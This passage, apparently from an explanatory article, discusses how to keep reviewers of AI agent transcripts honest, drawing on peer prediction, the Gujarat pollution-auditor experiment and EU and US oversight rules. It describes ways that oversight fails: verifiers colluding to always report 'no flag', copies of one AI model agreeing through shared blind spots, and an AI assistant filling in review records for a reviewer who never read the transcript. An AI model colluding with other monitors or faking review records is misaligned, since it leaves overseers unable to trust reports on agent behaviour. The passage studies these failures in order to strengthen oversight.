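Collusion is the main weakness. If both verifiers agree to always report "no flag", each earns 4 per item without checking anything, twice what honest checking earns. The guarantee covers only what a verifier should do when the others are honest. Zhao and colleagues show that it can withstand a small share of dishonest verifiers, but that share depends on the size of the rewards and penalties. With the scores above, their formula allows for one dishonest verifier among 27. They also prove that a small group gains nothing by coordinating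 its reports if its members don't share what they have seen. They leave open the case where members do share, because such a group can profit by submitting identical reports even when its members' observations differ.

Two reviewers can agree without conspiring if they each flag any transcript containing the word "delete" and read no further. Copies of one AI model may agree because they have the same blind spots, and peer prediction would reward them for it. An AI developer that plants its own violations knows the right answers, so it can score reviewers directly, which is simpler. Peer prediction would be more useful where no single organisation can be trusted with the answers, for instance if rival developers reviewed each other's systems.

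### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of rewards and audits for checkers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many factories to commission a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported bad results risked losing the customer.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this, and published the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran for two years. The other half kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

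1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so a factory could not shop around.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of from the factory.
3. Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but the true figure was 59%, based on the repeat measurements. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest people.

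Honest reports also led the factories to pollute less. The researchers measured emissions separately at the end of the study and found them 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at factories under the old system. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because nearly all of them were introduced together. The repeat measurements probably mattered a great deal. If an auditor saves 100 by inventing a reading and has a 20% chance of being caught, a penalty of only 500 is enough to deter them, and losing future work could easily cost that much.

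AI developers can copy some of this easily, because a transcript doesn't change between readings, which makes a review simpler to repeat than a smoke measurement. But most of the factories were breaking the particulate limit, so false reports were easy to expose. If only 0.1% of an AI agent's actions are violations, repeating 2,000 of 10,000 reviews would turn up about two violations, too few to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.

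Gujarat's auditors also had to report a number for every factory, so even when a factory complied, anyone could repeat the measurement and see whether the number was roughly right. A reviewer who only clicks "approve" gives an auditor nothing to compare. Requiring reviewers to record something specific, such as which outside websites the agent contacted and what it changed there, would make every repeated review informative. It would also make each check take more work, and an AI assistant could fill in the record for a reviewer who hadn't read the transcript.

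### What current rules demand

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal duty of human oversight for AI. It requires providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

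Amendments in 2026 postponed these high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, most coding agents would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

The Act requires overseers to have suitable tools, training and authority, which make checking possible but don't show that it happens. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't require anyone to test overseers with planted errors. An organisation could meet the article's specific requirements with a well-trained reviewer who approves everything. A regulator or court might still decide that such oversight isn't "effective", and then test results would be the obvious evidence to ask for.

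Article 14 requires a second reviewer in one case. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though there are exceptions for some policing and border uses. The word "separately" suggests the kind of independence that helped in Cymek's experiments. Article 12 requires the logs to identify the people who verified the match, which makes each of them accountable, but their names don't show whether they looked carefully.

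In the United States, the duties are voluntary. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. A company can meet the deadline by hiring an auditor, but this doesn't show what the auditor has examined.

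Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. They could also require companies to report what share of their agents' actions they monitor, how many planted violations their reviewers catch, and how often a repeated review reaches the same result. The two outside researchers who examined OpenAI's monitoring in July had enough access to investigate how much of its agents' activity the company monitored, so an auditor could reasonably ask for the same access. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have the same reason to please their customers as auditors in Gujarat had before the reform.
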